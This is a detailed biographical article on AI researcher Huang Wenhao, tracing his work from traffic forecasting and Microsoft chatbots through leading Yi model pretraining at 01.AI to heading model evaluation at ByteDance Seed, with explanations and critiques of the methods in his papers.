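# Huang Wenhao (黄文灏): career from research labs to 01.AI and ByteDance

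## Education and research posts before 2023

Huang Wenhao (黄文灏) is a Chinese AI researcher who has worked on traffic forecasting, chatbots, molecular prediction, the training of large language models and, most recently, their evaluation. He received his doctorate from Peking University in 2015 and then joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, according to *消息称字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏已离职*, a notice on the technology site DoNews (杨, 2026). Based on the affiliations in his papers, he was at a firm called Shanghai Discovering Investment by November 2018 and at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, by October 2022. In 2023 he joined Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, as a co-founder of the company, and led the training of its Yi models. He moved to Seed, ByteDance's research organisation for large models, in August 2024 and later ran its model evaluation.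 The Chinese press reported his departure on 19 October 2026.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training consists of showing the network examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time so that its output moves closer to the right one. In a "deep" network, the weights are arranged in several layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a piece of text that is roughly a word or part of one.

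A language model learns in stages. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how the model responds. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Little of Huang's work before 2023 involved language models of this kind, but well before then some of it used the idea of learning first from plentiful data and then from scarce data.

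### The sources and the name

Most of what is public about Huang's jobs comes from short press profiles published when he left ByteDance, and these are not fully independent of one another. The news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职* (2026) under the byline of a social-media account, 申妈的朋友圈, and 杨 credits the same account for the news. A day later, 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, a contributed column, repeated the outline of his career, as did a second Phoenix item on 2 November, *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026). None of them names anyone who worked with him before 2023.

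His papers are better evidence, but they first have to be separated from those of several other people who also publish as "Wenhao Huang". The computer-science bibliography dblp distinguishes at least five. Its entry for this one, *Wenhao Huang 0001*, points to namesakes in Illinois, at the University of Science and Technology of China, at Keio University and at Tianjin University. Different Chinese names can also have the same romanization. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's page *黄文浩 (Wenhao Huang)* is about a robotics student whose name ends in a different character that sounds the same as Huang's.

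A second bibliography site, csauthors.net, credits Huang with at least 111 papers from 2010 to 2025 on its page *Wenhao Huang*. A separate page with the same title lists papers the site has not sorted by person. It includes papers on lychee detection and analogue circuit design, but also language-model benchmarks like those Huang co-authored at ByteDance, so the count of 111 may well omit some of his work.

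### Which university first?

According to all four profiles, Huang earned his doctorate at Peking University. Only the 凤凰网 report of 19 October mentions his first degree, which it also places at Peking University, citing unspecified public material. dblp complicates this by listing two former affiliations, Peking University's Key Laboratory of Machine Perception and the School of Software Engineering at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The *Wenhao Huang* page on csauthors.net lists the same two in nearly the same words, so it looks like a copy rather than an independent source.

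The second affiliation probably comes from a single paper. dblp lists 22 papers for Huang up to 2015, and Kunqing Xie co-authored 21 of them. The other paper, from 2010, is about Monte-Carlo tree search, a method game-playing programs use to choose moves by simulating many continuations. Huang's four co-authors on that paper appear on none of the other 21.

Huang may have studied at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, written the game paper as an undergraduate, and moved to Peking University for his doctorate. The dates fit, because his first paper with Xie is also from 2010 and five years is an ordinary length for a doctorate. If so, the press is wrong about his first degree. Alternatively, dblp may have merged a namesake's paper into his entry, along with the affiliation. Either explanation would produce the same entry. The affiliation list is too unreliable to settle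 the question. In February 2026 it still listed him at 01.AI, which he had left in 2024, and it omitted Microsoft and BAAI. No public CV, thesis record or university page that would settle it has turned up.

### Traffic forecasting at Peking University

Huang's early papers with Xie study where people go, using mobile-phone billing records and GPS traces to find crowds, label places and predict destinations. His work extended to traffic flow, the number of vehicles passing a point in a given interval, with the 2013 conference paper "Deep Architecture for Traffic Flow Prediction". A journal version, which uses deep belief networks and multitask learning, followed in 2014 in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, with Huang as first author and Guojie Song, Haikun Hong and Xie as co-authors.

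A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learn one at a time. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2006, when networks with many layers were hard to train from random starting weights. Each neighbouring pair of layers forms a small model of its own, a restricted Boltzmann machine. The lower layer holds the data v, the upper layer holds hidden units h, and a table of weights W connects them. Given the data, hidden unit j switches on with probability

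p(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(b_j + Σ_i W_ij v_i),

where b_j is an adjustable offset and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The connection also runs the other way, so the hidden units can produce a reconstruction of the data. Training compares how often each pair of units is active together when real data drive the network and when its own reconstruction does, and moves each weight in proportion to the difference. No one has to supply correct answers at this stage.

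After the first pair of layers is trained, its weights stay fixed and the activity of its hidden units becomes the training data for the next pair. This repeats up the stack. An output layer is then added on top, and the network is trained for the first time on the quantity it must predict, such as the flow in the next interval. The prediction errors are used to adjust the weights of the whole stack. This is an early form of pretraining followed by fine-tuning, with sensor readings instead of text.

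Multitask learning forecasts several roads with one network instead of training a separate network for each. Each road has its own output at the top of the network, but all the roads share the layers underneath, and training minimises the sum of their errors. Rush hours and weekends look much alike on many roads, so the network can learn a pattern from all of them together even if it is faint in one road's data. However, roads with little in common can push the shared layers' weights in conflicting directions during training. The group studied how to choose which roads to train together in another 2014 paper, with Hong as first author, on grouping tasks for traffic forecasting.

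Huang continued to publish on reconstruction error after his doctorate. The phrase appears in three of his titles, from 2014, 2015 and 2020, and refers to the gap between an input and a network's reconstruction of it. A large gap suggests that the input is unlike anything in the training data. The titles concern combining several networks and correcting forecasts in real time, which both require some measure of when a network's output is less reliable. The 2020 paper, again written with Song, came out five years after Huang left Peking University.

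Huang's publication dates suggest that he took up deep learning early for someone working on transport, before it was the standard choice. The earliest title in his bibliography containing the word "deep" is that of the 2013 traffic paper. It appeared seven years after Hinton's method and one year after a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which drew much of the field to the approach. His research would have started before publication, and the 2010 game paper, if it is his, already used neural networks. 凤凰网 describes him as one of the first people in China to do research on deep learning, but its profile does not compare him with Chinese groups in speech and vision, which would be needed to support that claim.

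### Chatbots at Microsoft Research Asia

杨 reports that Huang worked at Microsoft on chatbots that complete tasks, such as booking a table or looking up a phone number, rather than chatbots that make conversation. In the same notice, 杨 says that Huang's research went into Office, Teams, LUIS and Bot Framework. LUIS was a Microsoft service that turned a user's sentence into a request a program could act on, and Bot Framework was a toolkit for building chatbots. 杨 does not say which results went into which product.

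*Learning Personalized End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) deals with restaurant booking and criticizes existing systems for answering every user alike. For example, when a user asks for a restaurant's "contact", a system that uses only the words of the conversation can't determine whether to give the phone number or the social-media account, both of which are in the database.

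Their starting point is a memory network, which does not compose replies but picks one from a list of candidates. It turns each earlier utterance into a vector (a list of numbers) and the latest utterance into a query vector q. It compares q with everything in memory, forms a weighted average o of the closest matches, adds o to q, and repeats. The final q selects the reply. Luo and colleagues made three additions:

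- A vector p, computed from the user's age, gender and diet, enters at every step, so that the update becomes q + o + p. The same vector raises or lowers the score of each candidate reply.
- A second memory holds conversations from other users with the same profile.
- A learned set of preferences over the database columns shifts the score of any reply that mentions an entry, for instance towards social media for younger users.

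On full conversations, the combined model chose the right reply 95.3% of the time, against 87.3% for the best earlier system. With only 1,000 training dialogues, the figures were 88.1% and 78.1%. On the subtask with ambiguous requests, the plain memory network scored 57%, and adding the profile vector or the second memory didn't change that score. Adding only the column preferences raised it to 81%. The second memory did help on full conversations, apparently because it held dialogues from similar users. When the researchers filled it with dialogues from random users instead, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.2%.

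These results come from an artificial dataset, so the link between age and contact method is a pattern in the data, not a finding about real diners. In a small test with people, three judges played 20 randomly generated profiles and scored the new model 27.6% higher than the plain memory network on task completion and 14.3% higher on satisfaction.

The other paper, *Text Assisted Insight Ranking Using Context-Aware Memory Network* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2018), describes a method for picking out the facts in a table that a reader would care about. Statistical significance is a poor guide, because a striking change in operating income may interest readers less than a modest one in total revenue. Nobody had labelled facts by importance, so the researchers derived labels from the text of companies' annual reports. If a sentence closely matches a fact from the report's own table, the writer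 presumably thought that fact worth mentioning. They built a dataset this way from 5,670 financial reports by 2,762 companies. A memory network then scored each fact, taking into account the others from the same table. Huang was a full-time employee and the other three authors were interns, so he was probably supervising.

According to footnotes in both papers, the work was done at Microsoft, and Zeng and colleagues name the Software Analytics group. Both papers list Huang at Shanghai Discovering Investment at the time of publication, so he had left Microsoft by November 2018, after at most about three years. The press profiles omit this post and list BAAI directly after Microsoft. His work at the firm and how long he stayed are not public.

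### BAAI: molecules, then instructions

凤凰网 and 杨 both report that Huang held two posts at BAAI, as technical lead of its health computing research centre and head of its innovative applications laboratory. Neither source gives a starting date. His research there was on AI for the life sciences. *PEMP* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022), on predicting the properties of molecules, is the only paper from those years that is clearly on that subject. Huang is fourth of its eight authors, and the two first authors did the work as interns at Tsinghua University, so the paper is better evidence of his field than of his personal contribution.

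Drug designers want to know whether a molecule dissolves, passes through membranes or is toxic, but data are scarce because each measurement takes a laboratory experiment. The six public datasets in the paper each hold between 642 and 7,831 molecules. Basic physical quantities are much easier to obtain because software can calculate them from theory, and a standard collection has them for 133,885 molecules. They are also relevant to drug design because, for example, how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule affects how it attracts neighbouring molecules and hence how well it dissolves.

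Sun and colleagues used five such quantities in two ways. As in the traffic work, they used multitask learning, training a shared network to predict the physical quantities and the drug-related property together. They also trained the network on the physical quantities first and then fine-tuned it on the small dataset. They applied both methods to two existing models, AttentiveFP and GROVER.

The paper says its methods "consistently outperform" the originals, but its own results don't support "consistently". Training in sequence did well. It cut AttentiveFP's error from 0.660 to 0.602 and GROVER's from 0.573 to 0.545 on lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Joint training made GROVER worse on four of the six datasets, including lipophilicity, where the error rose to 0.625. Neither method improved GROVER on the Tox21 toxicity data. Some of the gains are also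 small compared with the noise. On the smallest dataset, GROVER's error fell from 1.898 to 1.659, but results varied by about 0.4 depending on how the researchers split the data. GROVER may have had less to gain because it was already pretrained on unlabelled molecules.

Huang's first listed paper on language models, "Chinese Open Instruction Generalist" (COIG), came out in April 2023. It presents a dataset of Chinese instructions for fine-tuning. A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning on written requests paired with good answers teaches it to respond. Most such datasets were then in English, so a Chinese one filled an obvious gap. Huang is eleventh of twelve authors, a position that in this field often goes to a senior colleague rather than the person who did the daily work. Press reports date his move to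 01.AI only to 2023, so it is unclear how close he was to leaving BAAI when the dataset appeared. The first author, Ge Zhang, had not published with him before and later co-wrote dozens of papers with him at 01.AI and ByteDance.

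## Pretraining the Yi models at 01.AI, 2023 to 2024

Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to build large language models. According to 杨, Huang was the company's vice president for algorithms, in charge of pretraining and of work on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. In November 2023 the company released its first two Yi models, with about 6 billion and about 34 billion parameters. Both worked in Chinese and English, and anyone could download them.

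### Who led pretraining?

Sources from the time support Huang's role in pretraining well. TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI Unveils Open Source Model* (2023), published the week of the release, names Huang as vice president of technology and head of pretraining, and Dai Zonghong as head of AI infrastructure, the computing systems on which training runs. At a press session in May 2024, a question on Yi's progress went to Huang as the person in charge of model training, according to a transcript carried by the news portal Wenxuecity (2024). In January 2025, an interviewer from the business outlet LatePost called him 01.AI's former head of pretraining in an exchange with Lee, which appeared in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025).

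Huang's multimodal role is less clear, because the LatePost interviewer called Pan Xin the head of multimodal research. Pan may have worked under Huang, or they may have held the job at different times. When Lee described his management team in January 2025, five months after Huang left, he said Gu Xuemei was in charge of model training. She appears to have succeeded Huang, though Lee didn't say when she took over.

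*Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the models' technical report, lists 31 authors in alphabetical order and states that all contributed equally, so it doesn't show who did what. The list includes Huang and Dai, but neither Lee nor Gu under those names. Huang submitted the report to a preprint server, and the record still named him as submitter after a revision in January 2025, when he no longer worked at 01.AI. This is consistent with his being responsible for the work, but submitting a paper is an administrative task. It is reasonable to credit him with running the pretraining effort, but not with any particular method in the report.

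### Filtering the training text

Young and colleagues used an ordinary network design and put most of their effort into the text. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed material in several passes. Simple rules came first, such as blocklists of sites and words, limits on document length and checks for repeated lines. Trained models then scored what remained. One score was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a simple language model. For a text of N tokens,

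perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens)).

The researchers discarded pages with perplexity far above the average. A garbled page has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. Another model gave higher scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, and others detected toxic content and pages stitched together from unrelated sentences. These models were especially useful for Chinese text because Common Crawl's Chinese pages include a larger share of pornography and gambling, much of which simple rules missed. The researchers also grouped pages by meaning and excluded those they judged low quality.

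Duplicates need separate treatment, since a page that appears a thousand times in the training text has a thousand times the influence. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences, turns every sequence into a number with a fixed scrambling rule h, and keeps only the smallest number. For documents A and B,

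P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the share of their combined sequences that appears in both. Repeating this with many scrambling rules gives each document a short signature, and near-copies have signatures that mostly match. A further pass removed identical passages from documents that otherwise differed. Finally, the team cut back on less useful pages, mostly advertisements.

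The filtered dataset had 3.1 trillion tokens. Young and colleagues write that they would rather have 3 trillion tokens after heavy filtering than 10 trillion without it. But filtering for pages like Wikipedia tends to remove informal writing, which people also use with chatbots.

### Why 34 billion parameters?

The usual rule for dividing training compute between model size and data comes from a 2022 DeepMind study. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. The study found that, for a fixed number of operations, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. The study's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

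At 20 tokens per parameter, a 34-billion-parameter model would need about 0.7 trillion tokens. Young and colleagues put the optimum at around 1 trillion but used 3.1 trillion, or about 91 per parameter. The 6-billion model was trained on the same text, at more than 500 tokens per parameter. Training the 34-billion model took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than for Chinchilla, a model twice its size. Under the 20-token rule, that much compute would have suited a 73-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

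This makes sense because the rule covers only the compute used in training. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, and 01.AI wanted one that would run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 34 billion parameters need 68 gigabytes, but rounded to 4 bits each, they need 17. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

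Rounding reduced performance only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 34-billion-parameter chat model's score fell from 73.5% to 72.4% when the prompt included worked examples, and from 67.6% to 65.8% when it didn't. Both drops are somewhat larger than the "less than 1%" that Young and colleagues give elsewhere in the report.

### Fine-tuning and safety training

The team fine-tuned the models on fewer than 10,000 dialogues, at a time when some public datasets had hundreds of thousands or millions. Engineers checked every dialogue and repeatedly revised the set in response to user feedback. To balance skills such as mathematics and creative writing, they compared the results of using all the data for each skill, half of it, a quarter and so on down to 1/64. They then trained for 300 steps of 64 examples, or 19,200 examples in all, using each dialogue roughly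 twice.

To make the models safer, the team filtered the pretraining data to remove personal data and reduce sexual, violent and extremist text. The filter for toxic pages also covered "political propaganda", a category Young and colleagues don't define. For fine-tuning, the team listed risks including illegal activity, self-harm, privacy and cybersecurity, and less common ones such as superstition and "environmental disharmony". They wrote training examples for these risks and added prompts that imitated attacks on the model.

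Young and colleagues write that the attack prompts made the model more resistant to misuse, but they give no figures for this. They built an internal test of helpfulness and harmlessness but did not publish its results, saying the test might be unfair to other companies' models. That is a fair reason not to publish a ranking, but it doesn't explain why they left out a before-and-after comparison of Yi alone, which would have shown whether the safety training worked.

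### Longer inputs and extra layers

The first Yi models handled 4,096 tokens at a time, and the team extended this to 200,000. Yi encodes each token's position by splitting the vectors that the network compares into pairs of numbers and rotating pair i at position m through the angle m·b^(−2i/d), where d is the vector's length and b is a constant. When the network compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their rotations, which depends on how far apart they are. Training on short texts doesn't cover the differences that long distances produce. Raising b slows the rotation, so distant tokens produce angles closer to those covered in training.

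A short period of extra training on long documents, mostly books, completed the change. Its exact length is unclear because Young and colleagues give 10 billion tokens in one place and 5 billion in another. They also equate 5 billion tokens, in batches of 4 million, with 100 training steps, but the arithmetic gives 1,250. After this training, the larger model could find a single sentence hidden almost anywhere in a 200,000-token text, a test the team considered relatively easy. Its MMLU score fell from 76.3% to 75.6%.

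The team also made the 6-billion-parameter model deeper by copying 16 of its 32 layers, which gave it 48 layers and about 9 billion parameters. The copied layers' output was nearly the same as their input, so running them twice barely changed the MMLU score, which went from 63.2% to 63.0%. After the deeper model was trained on another 800 billion tokens, its MMLU score rose to 68.4%, and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, went from 12.8% to 39.0%. Young and colleagues present this as evidence for adding depth, but they don't report how the original 32-layer model performs after training on the same 800 billion tokens, so the extra text may explain most of the gain.

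### Did data quality explain the results?

These are the main scores, in per cent, that Young and colleagues report for models before fine-tuning. C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions and BBH of reasoning puzzles. The scores are now only of historical interest. Some come from reports by other developers, who may have used different prompts.

| Model | MMLU | C-Eval | BBH | Code | Mathematics |
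|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 69.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1 | 52.5 | 70.1 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| Falcon 180B | 70.4 | 57.8 | 54.0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.7 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| Llama 2 34B | 62.6 | – | 44.1 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 40.8 |
| Yi-6B | 63.2 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 21.1 | 18.6 |

Yi-34B did very well on exams, especially Chinese ones, but much less well on reasoning puzzles and code. In December 2023, its chat version had a rating of 1110 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1117 and GPT-4 Turbo had 1243. The 133-point gap means that voters would prefer GPT-4 Turbo to Yi about 68% of the time.

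Young and colleagues attribute Yi's performance primarily to the quality of its data. Their main evidence is that Yi-34B beat Falcon 180B, a model five times its size with "presumably" worse data, but the two differ in many other ways. When the Yi models came out, Lee also credited data quality for Yi-34B's lead over much larger models, according to The Decoder.

The Yi report contains no experiment that properly tests the pretraining filters. Such a test would train the same network twice on the same number of tokens, once with the filtered text and once with text from a weaker filter. Removing one filter at a time would also show which ones mattered. Young and colleagues explain that the pipeline is too complicated for an extensive search over its settings. That is understandable given the cost of training a 34-billion-parameter model, although smaller models would have been enough for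 a basic comparison. The team did compare fine-tuning datasets, and users' preference for the model's answers rose faster when the team added its own dialogues than when it added those of UltraChat, a much larger public set. This supports careful selection in fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about pretraining, which uses at least tens of thousands of times more text.

The closest comparison in the table is with Llama 2 34B, which is the same size and has nearly the same design. Yi-34B scored 13.7 points higher on MMLU, so something about its training made a large difference. Young and colleagues credit the larger number of tokens with a "substantial performance gain", but the quality of the data also changed, and the report's results can't separate the two effects.

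The deepened 9-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% on HumanEval, compared with 23.2% for Yi-34B, after training on newly collected text that contained more code. This suggests that the subject matter of training text can matter more than model size for a particular skill, but it isn't evidence about how clean the text is. Outsiders can't run the missing experiment because 01.AI didn't release its training text. *Yi*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a European index of how open AI models are, lists the base model's data as undocumented.

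### The Llama dispute

Days after the November 2023 release, a user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, asked 01.AI to rename two of Yi-34B's tensors (the tables of numbers that hold the model's weights). Yi-34B had the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, but 01.AI had given these tensors different names, so software written for Llama couldn't load the model. Several news outlets concluded that 01.AI had hidden its reliance on Meta's work. In February 2024 the New York Times went further and reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training it with new data.

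Lee replied that the company had followed standard industry practice. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, agreed with him in a response to the Times. It pointed out that nearly all language models share one basic design from 2017, and that Meta had invented none of the changes to it in Llama 2. Google researchers had devised some of them and the Chinese company Zhuiyi another. Mismatched names are also a common problem, which EleutherAI had run into with its own releases. 01.AI's guide to the models, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, also describes them as trained from scratch.

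The more serious charge would be that 01.AI started from Llama's trained weights, which Meta had spent money on data and computing to produce. The published specifications make simple copying very unlikely. Yi has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens against Llama 2's 32,000, and the layers of Yi-34B are 7,168 numbers wide, which matches no Llama model that Meta had released. The complaint about credit is stronger. In March 2024 Young and colleagues stated that Yi's code was based on Meta's implementation of Llama, which 01.AI had not said prominently in November 2023.

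### Huang on data, scaling and the gap with the United States

The only interview found with Huang from these years is the May 2024 press session. 01.AI had just released Yi-Large, a closed model with over 100 billion parameters that had placed seventh among the 44 models on Chatbot Arena. Lee did most of the talking, but reporters asked Huang several technical questions.

When asked whether AI developers were running out of training data, Huang said 01.AI had not met this problem and saw room for ten to a hundred times more data. He said recent findings in multimodal work might increase the supply by a similar factor again, but declined to explain how. He also said he believed in scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and that the company would keep building larger models. In Wenxuecity's transcript, he was more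 cautious about whether one model should handle text, images and sound together from the start. He called that an open question for experiments to decide, though early results looked promising to him.

Lee told the reporters that 01.AI had begun seven to ten years behind OpenAI and Google and had cut the gap to about six months. Huang disagreed, saying that the initial gap had never been that large, but gave no figure of his own. He thought 01.AI had caught up because it made the right decisions in the right order. He said it had spent a long time on data quality and small-scale tests before releasing anything, and had designed its algorithms and computing systems together. This matches the account in the Yi report, but Huang was responsible for those decisions, and neither he nor the report supported the explanation with a comparison.

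Huang also said he trusted the Arena more than fixed benchmarks because nobody can predict what its users will ask. When the questions are known, developers can generate training data aimed at them and raise one skill without making the model better overall. He thought this made comparisons between models unfair, but he didn't regard it as cheating, since the skill does improve. He said the model rankings from 01.AI's internal test, which was built from real use, had closely matched the Arena's.

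### 01.AI's retreat from pretraining

At that session, Huang said the company would keep pursuing larger models. Lee later told LatePost that Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, and that within weeks of the session, between May and June 2024, the company dropped its planned successor, Yi-X-Large. Huang left for ByteDance in August. The timing suggests he may have left because the company no longer wanted to build the largest models, but no statement from him confirms this. Asked about his departure and two others in the interview Wallstreetcn translated, Lee said only that people leave for different reasons, some to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and some for very high salaries.

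01.AI turned instead to a mixture of experts. In this design, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If E_i is the i-th expert and g_i the weight the router gives it, the output for input x is

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts only.

The model can then store a great deal while using only a fraction of its parameters at a time, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. The Yi report of March 2024 had described a dense network, which uses every parameter for every token, although it compared Yi with Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model. Lee said 01.AI began its own mixture-of-experts work when it dropped Yi-X-Large. If so, Huang was still in charge of pretraining then, and the company started on the design later than some of its rivals.

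The resulting model, Yi-Lightning, came out in October 2024, two months after he left. Lee said it ran several times faster than Yi-Large and cost a thirtieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, the highest of any Chinese model. At the launch, Lee denied reports that Chinese start-ups were giving up pretraining and promised that 01.AI would "never abandon" it, as quoted in TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024).

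Less than three months later, in January 2025, Lee confirmed that most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff would join a laboratory run jointly with Alibaba Cloud and become Alibaba employees. He denied that this was an acquisition or the end of pretraining, since a small team would stay to train fast, cheap models. His reasons were partly financial. Running 5,000 to 10,000 AI chips cost $200 million to $300 million a year, while 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million.

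Lee had also changed his mind about scaling. He now thought that going from 100,000 chips to a million might yield only the value of 300,000, and that internet text was being used up like a fossil fuel. Eight months earlier, in a session with Lee, Huang had told reporters nearly the opposite about data.

By March 2025, 01.AI was building its main business product on the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. It launched a platform that connects these models to companies' databases and software. In a Bloomberg interview that 01.AI published as *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), Lee compared DeepSeek's model to the core of the Windows operating system and 01.AI's platform to everything that makes the core usable. He expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to last among Chinese developers of the largest models. Much of Huang's old department now worked at Alibaba, and Huang himself worked at ByteDance.

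## Posts at ByteDance Seed, August 2024 to October 2026

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot app Doubao, set up Seed in 2023 to develop its large models. Huang's move there became public in August 2024. Chinese media reported that ByteDance had hired him and Qin Yujia, a start-up founder, and was secretly preparing a research institute for large models, according to Pandaily's English summary, *Former 01.AI Core Member Joins ByteDance's AI Team Amidst 01.AI's Strategic Refocus*.

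A person close to ByteDance partly corrected the story, saying that the company had long-term plans to strengthen its research on large models but had not decided to create an independent institution. The same person said Huang's job was technical project management and planning, and that he reported to Zhu Wenjia, who then ran Seed. Pandaily's early 2025 article *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* attributes nearly the same words about the institute to ByteDance itself. The unnamed person was therefore probably speaking for the company, which makes this the best-documented of Huang's jobs at ByteDance.

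The role was an odd fit for Huang, who had just spent more than a year leading pretraining at 01.AI. His new title suggests that he coordinated other people's projects rather than trained models. It is not publicly known which projects he managed.

01.AI responded to the news without explaining why he had left. According to Pandaily, the company said it had recently restructured to focus on its business, had hired leading model-training and product managers from China and abroad, and would soon release new products. The mention of new training managers reads as reassurance that 01.AI could replace him.

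In late January 2025 ByteDance started Seed Edge, a research project with a longer horizon than pretraining and regular model updates. Pandaily presented it as the outcome of the earlier rumours, but it was a project with five research directions, not the separate institute the media had described. Press profiles of Huang don't connect him with it.

### A new boss and a new job

Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025. According to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025), which drew on the Chinese outlet Jiemian, Wu took charge of foundational research while Zhu continued to lead Seed and the application of its models, and both reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. Zhu reported to Wu only after October 2025, according to 钛媒体. The change was therefore more gradual than in the press profiles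 of Huang, which describe Wu as taking over Seed when he joined.

Several algorithm and technology leaders began reporting to Wu instead of Zhu when Wu arrived. TechNode doesn't name them, but 凤凰网 reported in October 2026 that Huang was among those who changed managers. The two accounts are consistent and place Huang on Seed's research side rather than its applications side.

After the change, he mainly evaluated Seed's models. He also joined discussions about research direction and helped with recruiting. This account comes from the unnamed people behind the October 2026 report, and 杨 repeated it. Neither says when the change happened, how large his team was or which models it tested.

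The title "head of model evaluation" also calls for some caution, because the press has inflated titles at Seed before. In June 2026, reports of researcher Gu Quanquan's departure described him as head of Seed's drug-discovery and pretraining work. A person connected with Seed told Jiemian that Gu had worked on parts of both but led neither, according to 钛媒体's *字节Seed相关人士回应顾全全离职传闻* (2026). No similar correction of Huang's title has turned up.

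### What a head of evaluation decides

The public reports don't describe how Huang's team worked, but the job is similar in most labs that train large models. A training team constantly has to make choices, such as between two mixtures of training text or two versions of a fine-tuning method. It usually trains small models both ways and compares their test scores. Whoever picks the tests therefore strongly influences what the finished model is good at. If the tests contain a lot of competition mathematics and little office work, the team will tend to keep changes that help with mathematics.

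The evaluation team also has to work out which differences in scores are real. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much chance affects it, is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. When two models take separate tests of that size, chance alone can easily put them 4 or 5 points apart, so a training team that adopts every change that appears to add 2 points will adopt many that do nothing. Getting the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 1 point would take about 16,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both and that part of the noise cancels out.

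Tests also become less useful as questions leak into the training text or developers produce data aimed at them, a problem Huang had described to reporters in May 2024. The evaluation team then has to write new questions or keep some secret.

Before a release, the team usually compares the new model with the one already in use. The new version may be better at programming but worse at following instructions, and an average score would hide this. The team can set a minimum score for each skill, check whether any skill has become worse, and have people compare answers to real requests. It then reports whether the model is ready. In many companies the head of the lab or of the product makes the final decision, and it is not known whether Huang could stop a release at Seed.

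钛媒体 calls evaluation the compass that determines where the next stage of training goes. This is a fair description of the function, but it doesn't establish how much authority Huang had. Other teams also did a large part of ByteDance's evaluation work. The company had several groups that bought data, organised its labelling and then tested the trained models, according to DoNews' *10万亿参数大模型还没影，字节先造了个一级部门* (2026), a column that relied on reporting by the outlet 智能涌现. The data and evaluation team for Seedance, Seed's video-generation model, had more than a thousand people.

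### Seed in 2026

Huang's last year at Seed was difficult for its language models. In mid-February 2026, Seed released Seed 2.0, a key model of Wu's time in charge, to a limited response. At almost the same time, Zhipu released GLM-5, which the market saw as the first Chinese model comparable to Anthropic's Opus series. 陈 and 高 (2026) reported in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣* that several Seed teams spent the first half of the year reconsidering their approach. Seed's video and image models did much better.

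陈 and 高 attribute much of the weakness to coding, where large Chinese technology companies noticed the demand too late. An evaluation team should detect such a gap, but it is not public whether Huang's team did or whether anyone acted on it. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a meeting of all Seed staff that he could accept its models being behind for a while. He also opposed distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because he thought it would help Seed get closer to its competitors but not overtake them.

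Two reorganisations followed in August. According to the DoNews column, ByteDance gathered its scattered data teams, including their testing and quality control, into a department called AI Data and Safety, alongside Seed. Within Seed, the foundation-model division created four main departments, which TechNode lists as Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. Horizon RL works on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The two Posttrain names refer to training after pretraining, for business users and consumers respectively.

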